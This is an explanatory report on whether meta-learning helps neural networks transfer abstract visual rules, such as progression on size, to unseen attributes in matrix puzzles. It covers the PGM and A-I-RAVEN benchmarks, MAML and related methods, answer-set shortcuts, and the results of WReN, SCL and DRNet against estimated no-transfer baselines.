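# Meta-learning and the transfer of abstract visual rules to unseen attributes

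## Visual rule puzzles and learning across tasks

Abstract visual reasoning means solving picture puzzles whose answer depends on a hidden rule rather than on what the pictured objects are. The best-known example is the progressive matrix, a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing, which the solver completes from a set of candidate answers. The psychologist John Raven introduced the format in 1936 as an intelligence test. Machine-learning researchers now generate millions of these puzzles to test whether a neural network (a model whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights) can learn a rule in one setting and use it in another. One way to encourage this is meta-learning, which trains a model on many related tasks so that it learns a new task from few examples.

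### One puzzle, taken apart

In one example of a matrix puzzle, each panel contains a single shape. The first row shows a small, a medium and a large circle, all light grey. The second shows a small, a medium and a large square, all dark grey. The third has a small black triangle, a medium black triangle and an empty panel. The solver infers from the two complete rows that the shape grows from left to right while its colour stays the same, then applies both patterns to the third row and chooses the large black triangle from eight candidates. Most of the wrong candidates are near misses, such as a large grey triangle or a medium black one. Random guessing is correct 12.5% of the time.

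Size, colour and shape type are attributes, meaning properties of the drawn objects that a rule can govern. "Large" and "black" are values that attributes can take. A rule is the pattern that an attribute's values follow across a row. In this puzzle, progression governs size, and the constant rule governs colour and shape type. Progression can also govern colour, as in a row that runs from light grey through dark grey to black.

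In *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) used this vocabulary to generate puzzles. Each puzzle in their dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), starts as one to four triples of rule, object and attribute, such as progression on the colour of shapes. The generator picks values that obey each rule (under progression, they must strictly increase). It gives every other attribute either one fixed value or random values as a distraction, then draws the pixels. One triple can therefore produce many puzzles that look different but require the same reasoning.

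RAVEN, the other common dataset in this literature, has four rules. Constant leaves an attribute unchanged (*Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning*, 2025). Progression is the rule from the example above. Arithmetic makes the third value in a row the sum or difference of the first two, and "distribute three" puts the same three values in every row in a changing order. The survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) works through a RAVEN puzzle that combines several of these rules: each row contains the same three shapes, all shapes in a row are the same size, and the grey level in the third column is the sum of the other two.

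### Why researchers use them

Raven's matrices are a good indicator of human reasoning ability, even among highly educated people, but they stop being useful once a test-taker has practised too much and learned tricks specific to the test. Barrett and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for neural networks, which can memorise enormous amounts and exploit superficial statistics. They address this by generating the puzzles, so that they know the hidden structure and can make the training and test sets differ in one known way. For example, the number or size of shapes can increase monotonically in the training puzzles, while only colour intensity does in the test puzzles. A model that solves the test puzzles has evidently applied the idea of "monotonically increasing" flexibly. Photographs do not allow this control, because nobody can list every way in which two sets of them differ.

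Researchers call such a test out-of-distribution because the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Here, the researcher chose how the two differ. Whether colour itself is new depends on the rest of the training set. If colour followed other rules in training, such as the constant rule, then only the pairing of progression with colour is new. If no rule governed colour in training, colour is an unseen attribute in the strict sense, and the test is harder.

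A model can score above chance (12.5%) on RAVEN without finding the rule. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a model given only the eight answer panels, without the matrix, came close to a perfect score. The correct panel tended to have the attributes most common among the candidates. On I-RAVEN, a revised dataset that generates its answer sets differently, the same kind of model scores 12.5%. Results on the original RAVEN therefore need a check with the matrix removed before they count as evidence about rules.

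### Ordinary training and training in episodes

In ordinary training, the researcher pools all the training puzzles and fits one set of weights to them. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are, and each update moves the weights a small step against the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020) stress in their survey *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* that a person designs this procedure by hand and that the model typically starts from scratch on each new problem.

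Meta-learning aims to improve the learning procedure itself. It trains on whole tasks drawn from a task family, a set of related tasks. Hospedales and colleagues cite an older definition by the computer scientist Sebastian Thrun, under which a system learns to learn if its performance on tasks from a family improves with the number of tasks it has seen. An ordinary learner, by contrast, improves with more data from a single task.

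Each small task in meta-training is an episode, made up of a support set of examples from which the model learns the task and queries that test it. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) is based on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". An episode might give the model a handful of pictures labelled "cats" or "dogs" and ask it to label more pictures of cats and dogs. The next episode uses other labels. The classes at test time never occurred in training, but the model has practised using a support set to answer queries. With N classes to choose from, chance accuracy is 1/N. Training and test episodes need not match exactly. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, got better results by putting more classes into each training episode than they used at test.

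An episode of matrix puzzles could consist of four solved puzzles in which some attribute grows along each row, followed by two unsolved ones with the same rule. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) used a simpler problem, in which the network answers whether two shapes in an image are the same, so chance is 50%. Each of their ten tasks has its own type of shape, such as irregular polygons or arrows. An episode stays within one task and has 4, 6, 8 or 10 support images and three queries. They also trained networks of the same design in the ordinary way on the same images, with all the episodes flattened into one list, so any difference in the outcome comes from the training algorithm.

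### The two loss functions

The algorithm that Gupta and colleagues used is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. In the notation of Gupta and colleagues, t stands for a task, Lₜ for the loss on that task, and φ or θ for weights. The quantities that the two kinds of training minimise are:

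Ordinary training: Σₜ Lₜ(φ)

MAML: Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The ordinary loss adds up the errors on all tasks at one shared set of weights. MAML starts every task from shared weights θ, takes one inner gradient step of size α on that task alone to reach the adapted weights φₜ, and adds up the errors there. The outer step then updates θ to lower the total error after adaptation: θ ← θ − β∇Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where β is the outer step size. In a real episode, the inner gradient comes from the support set and the outer loss from the queries.

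A model with a single weight w and two tasks illustrates the difference. Task A has the loss w², so its best weight is 0. Task B has the loss 4(w − 10)², so its best weight is 10 and its errors count four times as much. Both step sizes are 0.1, the starting weight is 5, and, for simplicity, each task uses the same loss for its support set and queries.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start, w = 5 | 25 | 100 |
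| Gradient at the start | 10 | −40 |
| Weight after the inner step | 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 4 | 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 9 |
| Loss after the inner step | 16 | 4 |
| Gradient at the adapted weight | 8 | −8 |
| Change in the adapted weight per unit change in the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Contribution to the outer gradient | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | −8 × 0.2 = −1.6 |

The outer gradient is 6.4 − 1.6 = 4.8, so the outer step moves the start from 5 to 5 − 0.1 × 4.8 = 4.52. This one update lowers the total loss after adaptation from 20 to about 17.9.

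Ordinary training moves the weight in the opposite direction. The two gradients at 5 add up to −30, so a step of 0.1 moves the weight to 8, which happens to be the exact minimum of the ordinary loss. The minimum for MAML is at 2. Task B is steep, so one step from any starting weight covers four fifths of the distance to its best weight, and the starting weight can be far away. Task A is shallow, so the starting weight has to be close to its best weight. After one inner step, the total loss is 41.6 when starting from 8 and 12.8 when starting from 2, even though 8 is a much better weight for a model that never adapts.

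The factors 0.8 and 0.2 in the table are what Finn and colleagues mean by "a gradient through a gradient". The outer step uses them to account for how the inner step would have changed if the start had been different. Computing the factors takes extra work, and Finn and colleagues also tried a version that leaves them out. In this example, leaving them out would give 8 − 8 = 0 and the start would not move, though the numbers were chosen to make the factors matter.

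### Three ways to use a support set

Surveys usually sort meta-learning methods into three families, one of which includes MAML. This division still appears in recent work outside vision, such as *AbICL* (2026), a paper on ranking antibodies.

MAML and related methods learn starting weights. For a new task, the model takes a few gradient steps on the support set and then answers. Finn and colleagues aim for a model that is easy to fine-tune, and their method works with any model that learns by gradient descent. Hospedales and colleagues worry that one starting point may serve only a narrow range of tasks.

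Another family of methods learns a space for comparing examples. A network maps each picture to a point, and training places examples of the same class close together. Snell and colleagues average each class's support points to form a prototype, then assign a query to the class with the nearest prototype. Vinyals and colleagues instead label the query by a vote among the support examples, weighted by their similarity to the query. The network's weights do not change for a new task. Vinyals and colleagues warn that the method stops working as new tasks become very different from the training tasks.

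In the remaining family, the model takes the support set as part of its input. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) a sequence of study examples and a query. The examples paired made-up instructions with their outputs, and each episode had its own randomly generated grammar. The weights stayed frozen at test, so the network held what it learned about a new grammar in its activations. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, explain why the random grammars matter. If "jump" means B in one episode and C in the next, memorising a meaning for it is useless, and the network has to look the meaning up in the examples. They connect this to in-context learning, the ability of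 large language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

The families have different weaknesses, and sources differ on what they are. Hospedales and colleagues report that models that read the examples as input usually generalise less well to out-of-distribution tasks than models that take gradient steps. Four years later, Irie and Lake say that reading the examples often works better than MAML, provided the network is powerful enough. The two claims are compatible because Irie and Lake's concerns performance in general, but transfer to a new attribute depends on out-of-distribution performance.

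### The hypothesis under test

A network trained only on examples where size grows can treat "growing" and "size" as the same thing, and its training loss will never penalise the confusion. If the same rule applies to size in one episode, to the number of shapes in the next and to their position in a third, a solution tied to size fails on most of the queries. Training should then favour a representation of the rule that does not depend on the attribute, and this representation would also apply when the rule governs colour at test. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020) pursued this idea on matrix puzzles in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*. They meta-trained on "the same tasks with diverse attributes" and aimed to solve the same kind of problem with what they call unseen attributes.

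Irie and Lake argue that networks fail at a skill when the training objective provides neither an incentive for it nor a chance to practise it, and that meta-learning can supply both. Gupta and colleagues add a reason why episodes in particular might help. The outer step rewards weights that learn something from the support set that is still useful on different examples. The angles of one shape are seldom useful for the next, but sameness is. Variety in the attributes and training in episodes are therefore separate ingredients, and an experiment that adds both at once cannot show which one caused an improvement.

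There are also reasons to doubt that meta-learning will transfer rules to unseen attributes. Irie and Lake concede that it relies on networks generalising within the distribution of their training tasks, and that it inherits their weakness outside it. Transfer to colour, for example, would therefore depend largely on whether progression on colour falls within the distribution the network trained on. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-overfitting, in which what a model learned across its training tasks fails to carry over to new ones, and note that it is most common when training tasks are few. Lake and Baroni could generate a new grammar for every episode, but PGM and RAVEN have only five attributes each (size, type, colour, position and number), which leaves at most four for training once one is held out.

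## What "unseen attribute" means in each test

Kim and colleagues use "unseen attributes" to mean new values of a familiar attribute, shape type. Their training puzzles contain only triangles, squares and hexagons, and the unseen shapes are pentagons and circles. Barrett and colleagues use "entirely novel attributes" for a much larger change, in which every test puzzle but no training puzzle has a rule on the colour of shapes. A model could solve puzzles with pentagons and still be unable to apply any rule to colour, so scores from the two experiments measure different abilities.

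### PGM puzzles as sets of triples

The triples of rule r, object type o and attribute a behind a PGM puzzle form a set S:

S = {[r, o, a]}, with one to four triples

- r: progression, XOR, OR, AND or consistent union
- o: shape or line
- a: size, type, colour, position or number

For example, S = {[progression, shape, number], [OR, line, type]} describes a puzzle in which the number of shapes increases while an OR rule governs the line types. OR, AND and XOR build the third panel from the other two. When they govern the position of shapes, OR puts a shape wherever either panel has one, AND only where both do, and XOR only where exactly one does. Under consistent union, the three panels take their values from the same set in any order, much like "distribute three" in RAVEN.

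Five rules, two objects and five attributes would give 50 triples, but many make no sense. Line types such as "vertical" and "diamond" have no order, so they cannot progress. Barrett and colleagues allow 29 triples. All five rules can apply to shape size, shape colour, shape type and line colour. Four can apply to line type, three to shape position, and two to shape number. This makes seven combinations of object and attribute, counting shape colour and line colour separately.

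### The eight PGM regimes

Barrett and colleagues built eight versions of the dataset, which they call regimes. Each has 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles that resemble them, and 200,000 test puzzles that differ from them in a known way. The drop from validation to test accuracy measures how much that difference lowers accuracy. Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test accuracy itself across regimes, because the test sets may also differ in difficulty.

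In the neutral regime, training and test puzzles can contain any triples, and only the drawings differ. It measures ordinary learning.

The interpolation and extrapolation tests keep the rules, attributes and pairings from training but use new values of colour and size, the two attributes that PGM treats as ordered. Colour has ten grey levels, and size also has ten settings. Interpolation trains on the even-numbered settings and tests on the odd-numbered ones, so four of the five test settings lie between familiar ones and the fifth lies just past the end of the training range. Extrapolation trains on the lower half of the scale and tests on the upper half, so a model that learned progression from the five smallest sizes has to recognise it in the five largest. Every puzzle in both regimes has a rule on colour or size, so a model cannot avoid the new values.

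Two other regimes hold out combinations. About 400 pairs of triples can appear together in a puzzle, and Barrett and colleagues used 360 for training and 40 for testing. They also split pairs of attributes, with 16 for training and four for testing. In both regimes, the model has trained on every part of a test puzzle, but not on those parts in combination.

The held-out triples regime comes closest to testing whether a model that has learned progression on size can use it on colour. Barrett and colleagues reserved seven of the 29 triples for testing. They chose these at random, except that each attribute had to appear exactly once, which is possible only if shape colour and line colour count as two attributes. If [progression, shape, colour] is one of the seven, training still includes progression on shape size and XOR on shape colour, so the rule and the attribute are both familiar and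 only their pairing is new.

The held-out shape-colour regime excludes from training all five triples that involve the colour of shapes, and every test puzzle contains at least one of them. The held-out line-type regime does the same with the four triples that involve line type.

Shape colour is strictly an unseen attribute, but colour in general is not, because the training puzzles include rules on line colour. Barrett and colleagues remark that a person who can apply XOR to line colour would almost certainly manage it with shape colour. The training puzzles also show coloured shapes, but those colours follow no rule, so they never help to find the answer. A model can therefore learn to ignore shape colour, which is worse preparation for the test than never having seen coloured shapes.

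### A-I-RAVEN

PGM is so large that most later researchers preferred RAVEN and its revisions, which have 70,000 puzzles. Those datasets had no held-out attributes until Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, added them to I-RAVEN. The first part of the name is short for "Attributeless-I-RAVEN". In the original I-RAVEN, any of the four RAVEN rules can govern any attribute in training and in testing. In A-I-RAVEN, each held-out attribute a has one fixed training rule, r*(a). The rules available to an attribute are:

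- held-out attribute, in training and validation: only r*(a)
- held-out attribute, in testing: any rule except r*(a)
- any other attribute: all four rules, throughout

In the regime called A/Color, for example, colour stays constant along every row of every training puzzle. In the test puzzles it always changes, by progression, arithmetic or distribute three. There are ten regimes, four of them primary and six extended:

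| Regimes | Held out | Rule in training | Rules in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A/Color, A/Size, A/Type, A/Position (primary) | One attribute | Constant | The other three |
| A/ColorSize, A/ColorType, A/SizeType | Two attributes | Constant for both | The other three |
| A/Color-Progression | Colour | Progression | Constant, arithmetic, distribute three |
| A/Color-Arithmetic | Colour | Arithmetic | Constant, progression, distribute three |
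| A/Color-DistributeThree | Colour | Distribute three | Constant, progression, arithmetic |

A/Position also covers the number of objects, since adding an object necessarily changes which positions are full.

A/Color holds out either an attribute or only some rule–attribute pairs, depending on whether "constant" counts as a rule. It does in RAVEN, so colour follows a rule in training and the test introduces three unseen pairs. In PGM, which has no such rule, no rule governs an attribute that never changes, so by that standard colour in A/Color would be an unseen attribute. But a model trained on PGM without shape-colour rules can ignore the colour of shapes, whereas a model trained on A/Color learns to choose the answer whose colour matches its row, which is wrong for every test puzzle.

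The three regimes at the bottom of the table are clearer cases of unseen rule–attribute pairs. In A/Color-Progression, colour changes in an orderly way throughout training, and the model then has to recognise other colour patterns.

Whether a test puzzle contains anything new also depends on its layout. I-RAVEN has seven layouts: a single object, a two-by-two grid, a three-by-three grid, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, one object inside another, and a grid inside an object. Position can vary only in the three layouts that contain a grid. In the other four, an A/Position test puzzle contains nothing new, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk found near-perfect scores there. An average over all seven layouts hides the difference between these four and the three with grids.

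### Other tests on the same scale

Some experiments change the layout but keep the same rules and attributes. Spratley, Ehinger and Miller, in *A Closer Look at Generalisation in RAVEN*, trained models on puzzles with objects side by side and tested them on puzzles with one object above the other, and the reverse. Their best model, Rel-AIR, has a component that splits pictures into objects, and they trained that component on pictures from every layout. The test layout was therefore new only to the part of the model that reasons about the objects.

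Tests also commonly change the shapes. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the only test shapes are pentagons and circles. Progression and distribute three both need three different values in a row, so neither can govern shape type in those puzzles. Any such rule must apply to another attribute, and the new shapes mostly serve to display it. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses this design explicitly. Its rules govern scale, grey level and rotation, while the objects change from simple ones, such as rectangles and ellipses, to visually distinct ones. This tests whether a model can separate a rule from the object that displays it, but not whether the rule transfers to another attribute.

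In a Bongard problem, the solver sees six pictures that share a concept and six that violate it, then decides whether a new picture fits. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *BONGARD-LOGO*, use "attribute" for the concept itself, such as "convex" or "symmetric", and not for a property that a rule governs across panels. They removed one concept, "have eight straight lines", from training, along with all its combinations with other concepts. They chose it because training already included similar concepts with other numbers of lines, so it should require little extrapolation. The concept is unseen by definition, but if the number of straight lines counts as an attribute, eight is only an unseen value of it.

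*RuleForge* (2026) holds out combinations of rules in a dataset called Bongard-Forge 100k. Its 3,500 hardest test problems come from 24 combinations that do not occur in training. Separate training material, made up of programs that generate pictures, covers all 62 basic rules, so the novelty is in the combinations, as in PGM's regime of held-out pairs of triples.

The table orders these tests from the least to the most that is new:

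| What is new in testing | Tests |
|---|---|
| The drawings | PGM neutral, ordinary I-RAVEN |
| The layout | Spratley and colleagues, side by side to one above the other |
| Values of a familiar attribute | PGM interpolation and extrapolation, pentagons and circles in Kim and colleagues, new shapes in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* |
| A concept with close relatives in training | "Have eight straight lines" in Nie and colleagues |
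| Combinations of familiar parts | PGM held-out pairs of triples and of attributes, *RuleForge* |
| Rule–attribute pairs | PGM held-out triples, A/Color-Progression, A/Color-Arithmetic, A/Color-DistributeThree |
| Any change along the row in an attribute | The four primary A-I-RAVEN regimes and the three with two held-out attributes |
| Any rule on an attribute of one object type | PGM held-out shape-colour and line-type |

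This order does not reflect difficulty. The best model that Barrett and colleagues tested lost more accuracy in extrapolation than in any other regime, although only the values were new. No test removes an attribute from the pictures altogether, and no PGM regime removes all colour rules for both lines and shapes.

The number of test puzzles can make the evidence look broader than it is. The 3,500 problems in *RuleForge* are drawings of 24 combinations. PGM's 200,000 held-out-triples puzzles all depend on the same seven triples, and the 320 Bongard-LOGO problems in the set for new concepts all involve eight straight lines. A large test set gives a precise score for the items the researchers held out, but it is much weaker evidence about other items. A different choice of seven triples might have given a different result.

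### When the answer panels reveal the answer

A model can also pass a transfer test on the original RAVEN without transferring any rule, because the generator makes each wrong candidate by changing one attribute of the correct panel. If the correct panel is a large black triangle, and three of the seven wrong candidates differ from it in colour, two in size and two in shape, then five of the eight candidates are black, six are large and six are triangles. A model can therefore find the correct panel by combining the most common value of each attribute.

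Spratley and colleagues, whose model scored above 90% from the candidates alone, also found that a model could learn to look for the most common features in one layout and then use this shortcut in another. This is a serious problem for research on transfer, because a model may be transferring the shortcut instead of the rule. The network CoPINet is especially likely to learn this shortcut because it is designed to compare the candidates with one another. Kim and colleagues built on CoPINet and generated their pentagon-and-circle puzzles with RAVEN's public code, so the shortcut was probably available in their experiment too.

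Spratley and colleagues propose changing the model so that it scores each candidate together with the matrix, without access to the other candidates. This prevents the model from comparing candidates but leaves the dataset unchanged, so every later user of RAVEN has to take the same precaution.

I-RAVEN, which Sheng Hu and colleagues published in 2021, instead repairs the dataset by generating the candidates so that the correct one does not stand out. Małkiński and Mańdziuk built their benchmarks on its code. Models that see only the candidates score at chance on I-RAVEN, which shows that the repair works.

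PGM has a smaller leak. Barrett and colleagues trained a model on the candidates alone, and it scored 22.4% in the neutral regime. On puzzles with a single triple, it scored 30.1% when the rule was OR and 15.7% when it was progression. Most of the advantage disappears in the held-out regimes, where the same kind of model scored 14.1% in extrapolation, 11.6% with held-out triples and 12.5% with held-out shape-colour. The sensible baseline is therefore about 22% for the neutral regime and close to chance for the held-out regimes.

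### What a model with no transfer would score

Even with a fair set of candidates, 12.5% is too low a baseline for A-I-RAVEN, because a model that cannot use colour can still eliminate candidates by size and shape type. How many remain depends on how the candidates differ from one another.

The following estimate is an original calculation, not a published figure. It assumes that I-RAVEN's generator picks three attributes of the correct panel, chooses one wrong value for each, and uses all 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations as the candidates. Each of an attribute's two values would then appear in exactly four candidates, so neither would be more common. This is consistent with the 12.5% score of models that see only the candidates.

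In the large black triangle example, the wrong values are "medium", "grey" and "square". A solver that handles size and shape type, but not colour, is left with the large black triangle and the large grey triangle, and guesses correctly 50% of the time. A solver that handles only shape type is left with four triangles and scores 25%. In general, a solver that cannot handle k of the three attributes scores (1/2)ᵏ.

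These figures apply directly to the layout with a single centred object, where only shape type, size and colour can vary. Other layouts have more attributes, and the generator may leave the held-out one unchanged, in which case the solver does not need it. A grid has four attributes, counting the arrangement of the objects. If the generator picks three of them at random, colour is included in 75% of puzzles, where the solver scores 50%, and absent from the other 25%, where it scores 100%, for an average of 62.5%. Two objects side by side have six attributes, three for each object, and the same reasoning gives 55%.

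The table compares the estimates with DRNet's test scores in the A/ColorType regime. DRNet, one of the strongest models Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested, solved 96.0% of the validation puzzles in this regime, so it handled familiar rules well.

| Layout | Estimate, one attribute held out | Estimate, two held out | DRNet, A/ColorType |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 50% | 25% | 22.7% |
| Two-by-two grid | 62.5% | 37.5% | 36.7% |
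| Three-by-three grid | 62.5% | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| Side by side | 55% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| One above the other | 55% | 27.5% | 23.0% |

DRNet's scores are within five points of the estimate for two held-out attributes in all five layouts, and they rise for grids as the estimate does. Such a close match would be unlikely if the assumption about the candidates were far wrong. It also suggests that DRNet transferred almost nothing to colour and shape type in this regime, even though its scores are two to three times chance.

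A/Position is a more extreme case. A solver that cannot transfer rules should still get nearly everything right in the four layouts where position cannot vary. Even if it scored only 50% in the other three, its average would be about 79%. The best average that Małkiński and Mańdziuk report for A/Position is 77.5%, so this score is not evidence of transfer.

The same caution applies to PGM, though the calculation is not as simple for its candidates. A test puzzle in the held-out shape-colour regime needs only one triple with shape colour and can have up to three familiar triples. A model could use the familiar triples to eliminate some candidates and score above 12.5% without any grasp of shape colour.

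The estimates are not a minimum either, because a model can do worse than guessing. The network MRNet scored 2.7% on A/Type puzzles with a single object. In training, every row repeated the same shape, so MRNet probably learned to choose candidates that repeat a shape from the row, and these are wrong in the test puzzles. Unlike a score near 50%, a score far below 12.5% can reveal that a model is applying a learned rule where it doesn't hold.

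## Rule transfer under ordinary training

In 2018, Barrett and colleagues used ordinary training on a single pool of puzzles to produce a model that could partly recombine familiar rules but could hardly apply them to an unfamiliar attribute. They ended the study by naming meta-learning as one strategy they planned to try next. The model's scores on PGM and those of 13 models on A-I-RAVEN are the baseline for meta-learning to improve on.

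### How WReN scores a candidate

The model is the Wild Relation Network, or WReN, named after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. WReN judges one candidate at a time. It places the candidate in the empty panel, and a small image-processing network turns each of the nine panels into a vector (a list of numbers) with a tag for its position. A network g then takes two vectors at a time and outputs a description of how the two panels relate. WReN adds up the descriptions of all pairs, and another network, f, turns the total into a score:

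sₖ = f(Σ g(y, z)), where y and z run over the eight given panels and candidate k

WReN repeats this for all eight candidates and chooses the one with the highest score. In the puzzle with the growing triangle, g could encode the relation between the medium triangle and the large black candidate as "same colour, one step larger", and f could compare this with the pairs from the complete rows. WReN learns these encodings through training, which only rewards a high score for the correct candidate.

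WReN solved 62.6% of the test puzzles in the neutral regime. The best of the standard image networks, a ResNet that also scored one candidate at a time, solved 48.0%. Among puzzles with a single triple, WReN's accuracy was 80.1% when the rule governed number and 26.4% when it governed size. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble detecting small differences in size. Some failures to transfer a rule may likewise occur because the model cannot distinguish an attribute's values well enough to apply the rule to it.

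### Familiar rules in new places

The table gives WReN's accuracy in per cent in the eight PGM regimes. The two columns on the right show its accuracy when it was also trained to identify the rules.

| Regime | Validation | Test | Validation, naming rules | Test, naming rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0 | 62.6 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | 79.0 | 64.4 | 92.3 | 67.4 |
| Held-out pairs of attributes | 46.7 | 27.2 | 73.4 | 51.7 |
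| Held-out pairs of triples | 63.9 | 41.9 | 74.5 | 56.3 |
| Held-out triples | 63.4 | 19.0 | 80.0 | 20.1 |
| Held-out line-type | 59.5 | 14.4 | 78.1 | 16.4 |
| Held-out shape-colour | 59.1 | 12.5 | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | 69.3 | 17.2 | 93.6 | 15.5 |

WReN's accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the test puzzles combined familiar triples in new ways. It still scored far above the model given only the candidate answers, which got 15.0% on held-out pairs of triples and 12.7% on held-out pairs of attributes. Barrett and colleagues conclude that WReN had not simply memorised each set of triples as a separate pattern.

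WReN's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 19.0% when a single triple was new, meaning that the rule and the attribute were both familiar but their pairing was not. The rules did not transfer to held-out attributes, where WReN scored 14.4% on line type and 12.5% on shape colour, the same as the model that was not shown the matrix.

Chance is a fair baseline for these two regimes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk note in their survey that PGM puzzles have 1.37 rules on average, compared with 6.29 in RAVEN, so a model that cannot use shape colour usually has no other rule for eliminating candidates.

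### Training a model to name the rules

Barrett and colleagues suspected that a model would generalise better if it also had to explain its answers. They gave every training puzzle a label of 12 binary digits, one for each object type, attribute and rule in PGM. A digit is 1 if that item occurs anywhere in the puzzle's triples. WReN had to predict the label as well as the answer, and the two errors went into one loss:

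L = L(answer) + β · L(label)

With β = 0 the label has no influence. The columns on the right of the table use β = 10.

Naming the rules helped most with new combinations. Accuracy rose from 27.2% to 51.7% on held-out pairs of attributes and from 41.9% to 56.3% on held-out pairs of triples, but barely changed on held-out triples or held-out attributes. In the shape-colour regime, validation accuracy rose by 26 points and test accuracy by half a point, so WReN became much better at puzzles like those it trained on but hardly any better at applying a rule to shape colour.

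The form of the label may be part of the reason. The label lists the parts without pairing them, so a puzzle with progression on shape size and OR on line colour has the same label as one with OR on shape size and progression on line colour. A network can produce such labels by learning a separate detector for every triple in the training set, and those detectors don't help with triples outside it.

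Later models improved on WReN without closing the gap. The survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk lists PGM scores for 32 methods, counting variants of the same model, but only nine had results in all eight regimes. On held-out shape colour, these nine scored between 12.5% and 16.9%. Four of them were versions of SCL, a small network designed to discover attributes and rules as separate parts. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The Scattering Compositional Learner* and report that it greatly improved generalisation to unseen analogies. Naming the rules raised SCL's accuracy on held-out pairs of attributes from 40.8% to 79.6%, but on held-out shape colour it scored 98.3% in validation and 12.6% in the test.

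The best scores elsewhere were 30.8% on held-out triples, also by a version of SCL, and 30.1% on held-out line type, by MRNet. Both are clearly above chance, so ordinary training can produce some transfer to unseen rule–attribute pairs and to line type. However, both are far below the same models' scores on familiar puzzles.

### Thirteen models on A-I-RAVEN

Małkiński and Mańdziuk presented their A-I-RAVEN experiments at IJCAI 2025. They trained 13 published models on each regime, using 42,000 puzzles for training, 14,000 for validation and 14,000 for testing. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, and the scores below are averages over these runs. Every model also learned to name the rules.

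All 13 models used the same training settings, without tuning for each one. This makes the comparison even-handed, but some models did far worse than their designers reported. CPCNet, for example, reached 70.4% on ordinary I-RAVEN instead of the reported 98.5%, and SCL reached 83.4% instead of 95.0%. The results are therefore better evidence about the gap between familiar and held-out rules than about which model is best.

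These are the average test scores, in per cent, of the three models that did best overall:

| Model | I-RAVEN | Colour held out | Size held out | Type held out | Colour and type held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCL | 83.4 | 65.1 | 65.6 | 49.5 | 32.0 |
| DRNet | 90.9 | 70.0 | 54.3 | 44.3 | 29.5 |
| RelBase | 89.6 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 44.1 | 29.7 |

SCL has 0.6 million weights, RelBase 1.3 million and DRNet 24.7 million, but DRNet did not consistently outperform the smaller models on held-out attributes.

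A score of 65% is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because a model that handles the familiar attributes perfectly and guesses on the rest would score 50% with one held-out attribute and 25% with two. These baselines depend on I-RAVEN's eight candidates combining two values of each of three attributes, which *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) confirms.

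The baseline is exact only for a single object and is higher in other layouts (an estimated 62.5% in grids with one attribute held out), so the single-object scores are the cleanest comparison:

| Held out | No transfer | SCL | DRNet | RelBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Size | 50 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 59.3 |
| Type | 50 | 47.5 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| Colour and size | 25 | 40.8 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
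| Size and type | 25 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| Colour and type | 25 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 23.2 |

All three models show some transfer to unseen colours and sizes, beating the baseline by 9 to 21 points. They also beat it when colour and size are both missing from training. They show no transfer to unseen shape types. When colour and type are both held out, the models lose their advantage on colour too, and SCL's 25.9% is what guessing on both attributes would give. The 32.0% in the table of averages is higher only because it includes layouts with a higher baseline.

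The evidence for colour is weaker outside the single-object layout. DRNet scored 65.9% and 63.9% on the two plain grids, barely above the estimated 62.5%. SCL's results for size are the most consistent. They exceed the estimates for a single object (66.2% against 50%), the two plain grids (72.1% and 67.0% against 62.5%), and two objects side by side or one above the other (61.7% and 62.0% against 55%).

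Even the gains on single objects may not mean that progression or arithmetic transferred. Under distribute three, the correct colour already appears in both complete rows, while a wrong colour often appears nowhere in the matrix. A model that favours colours that appear elsewhere in the puzzle would get most of these cases right. If the three test rules are equally common and the model guesses on the other two, it could score up to 67%, by this report's own estimate. On colour, DRNet and RelBase do not meaningfully exceed that figure, and SCL's 71.3% varies by about five points between seeds. Separate scores for each rule would show whether progression and arithmetic transferred.

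### Scores far below the baseline

In the held-out-type regime, MRNet solved 93.0% of the validation puzzles but 19.4% of the test puzzles. The test score is above chance but far below what a model would score by ignoring shape type. Averaged into that score are results of 48.0% and 44.9% on the two plain grids and between 2.7% and 9.0% on the four layouts without a grid.

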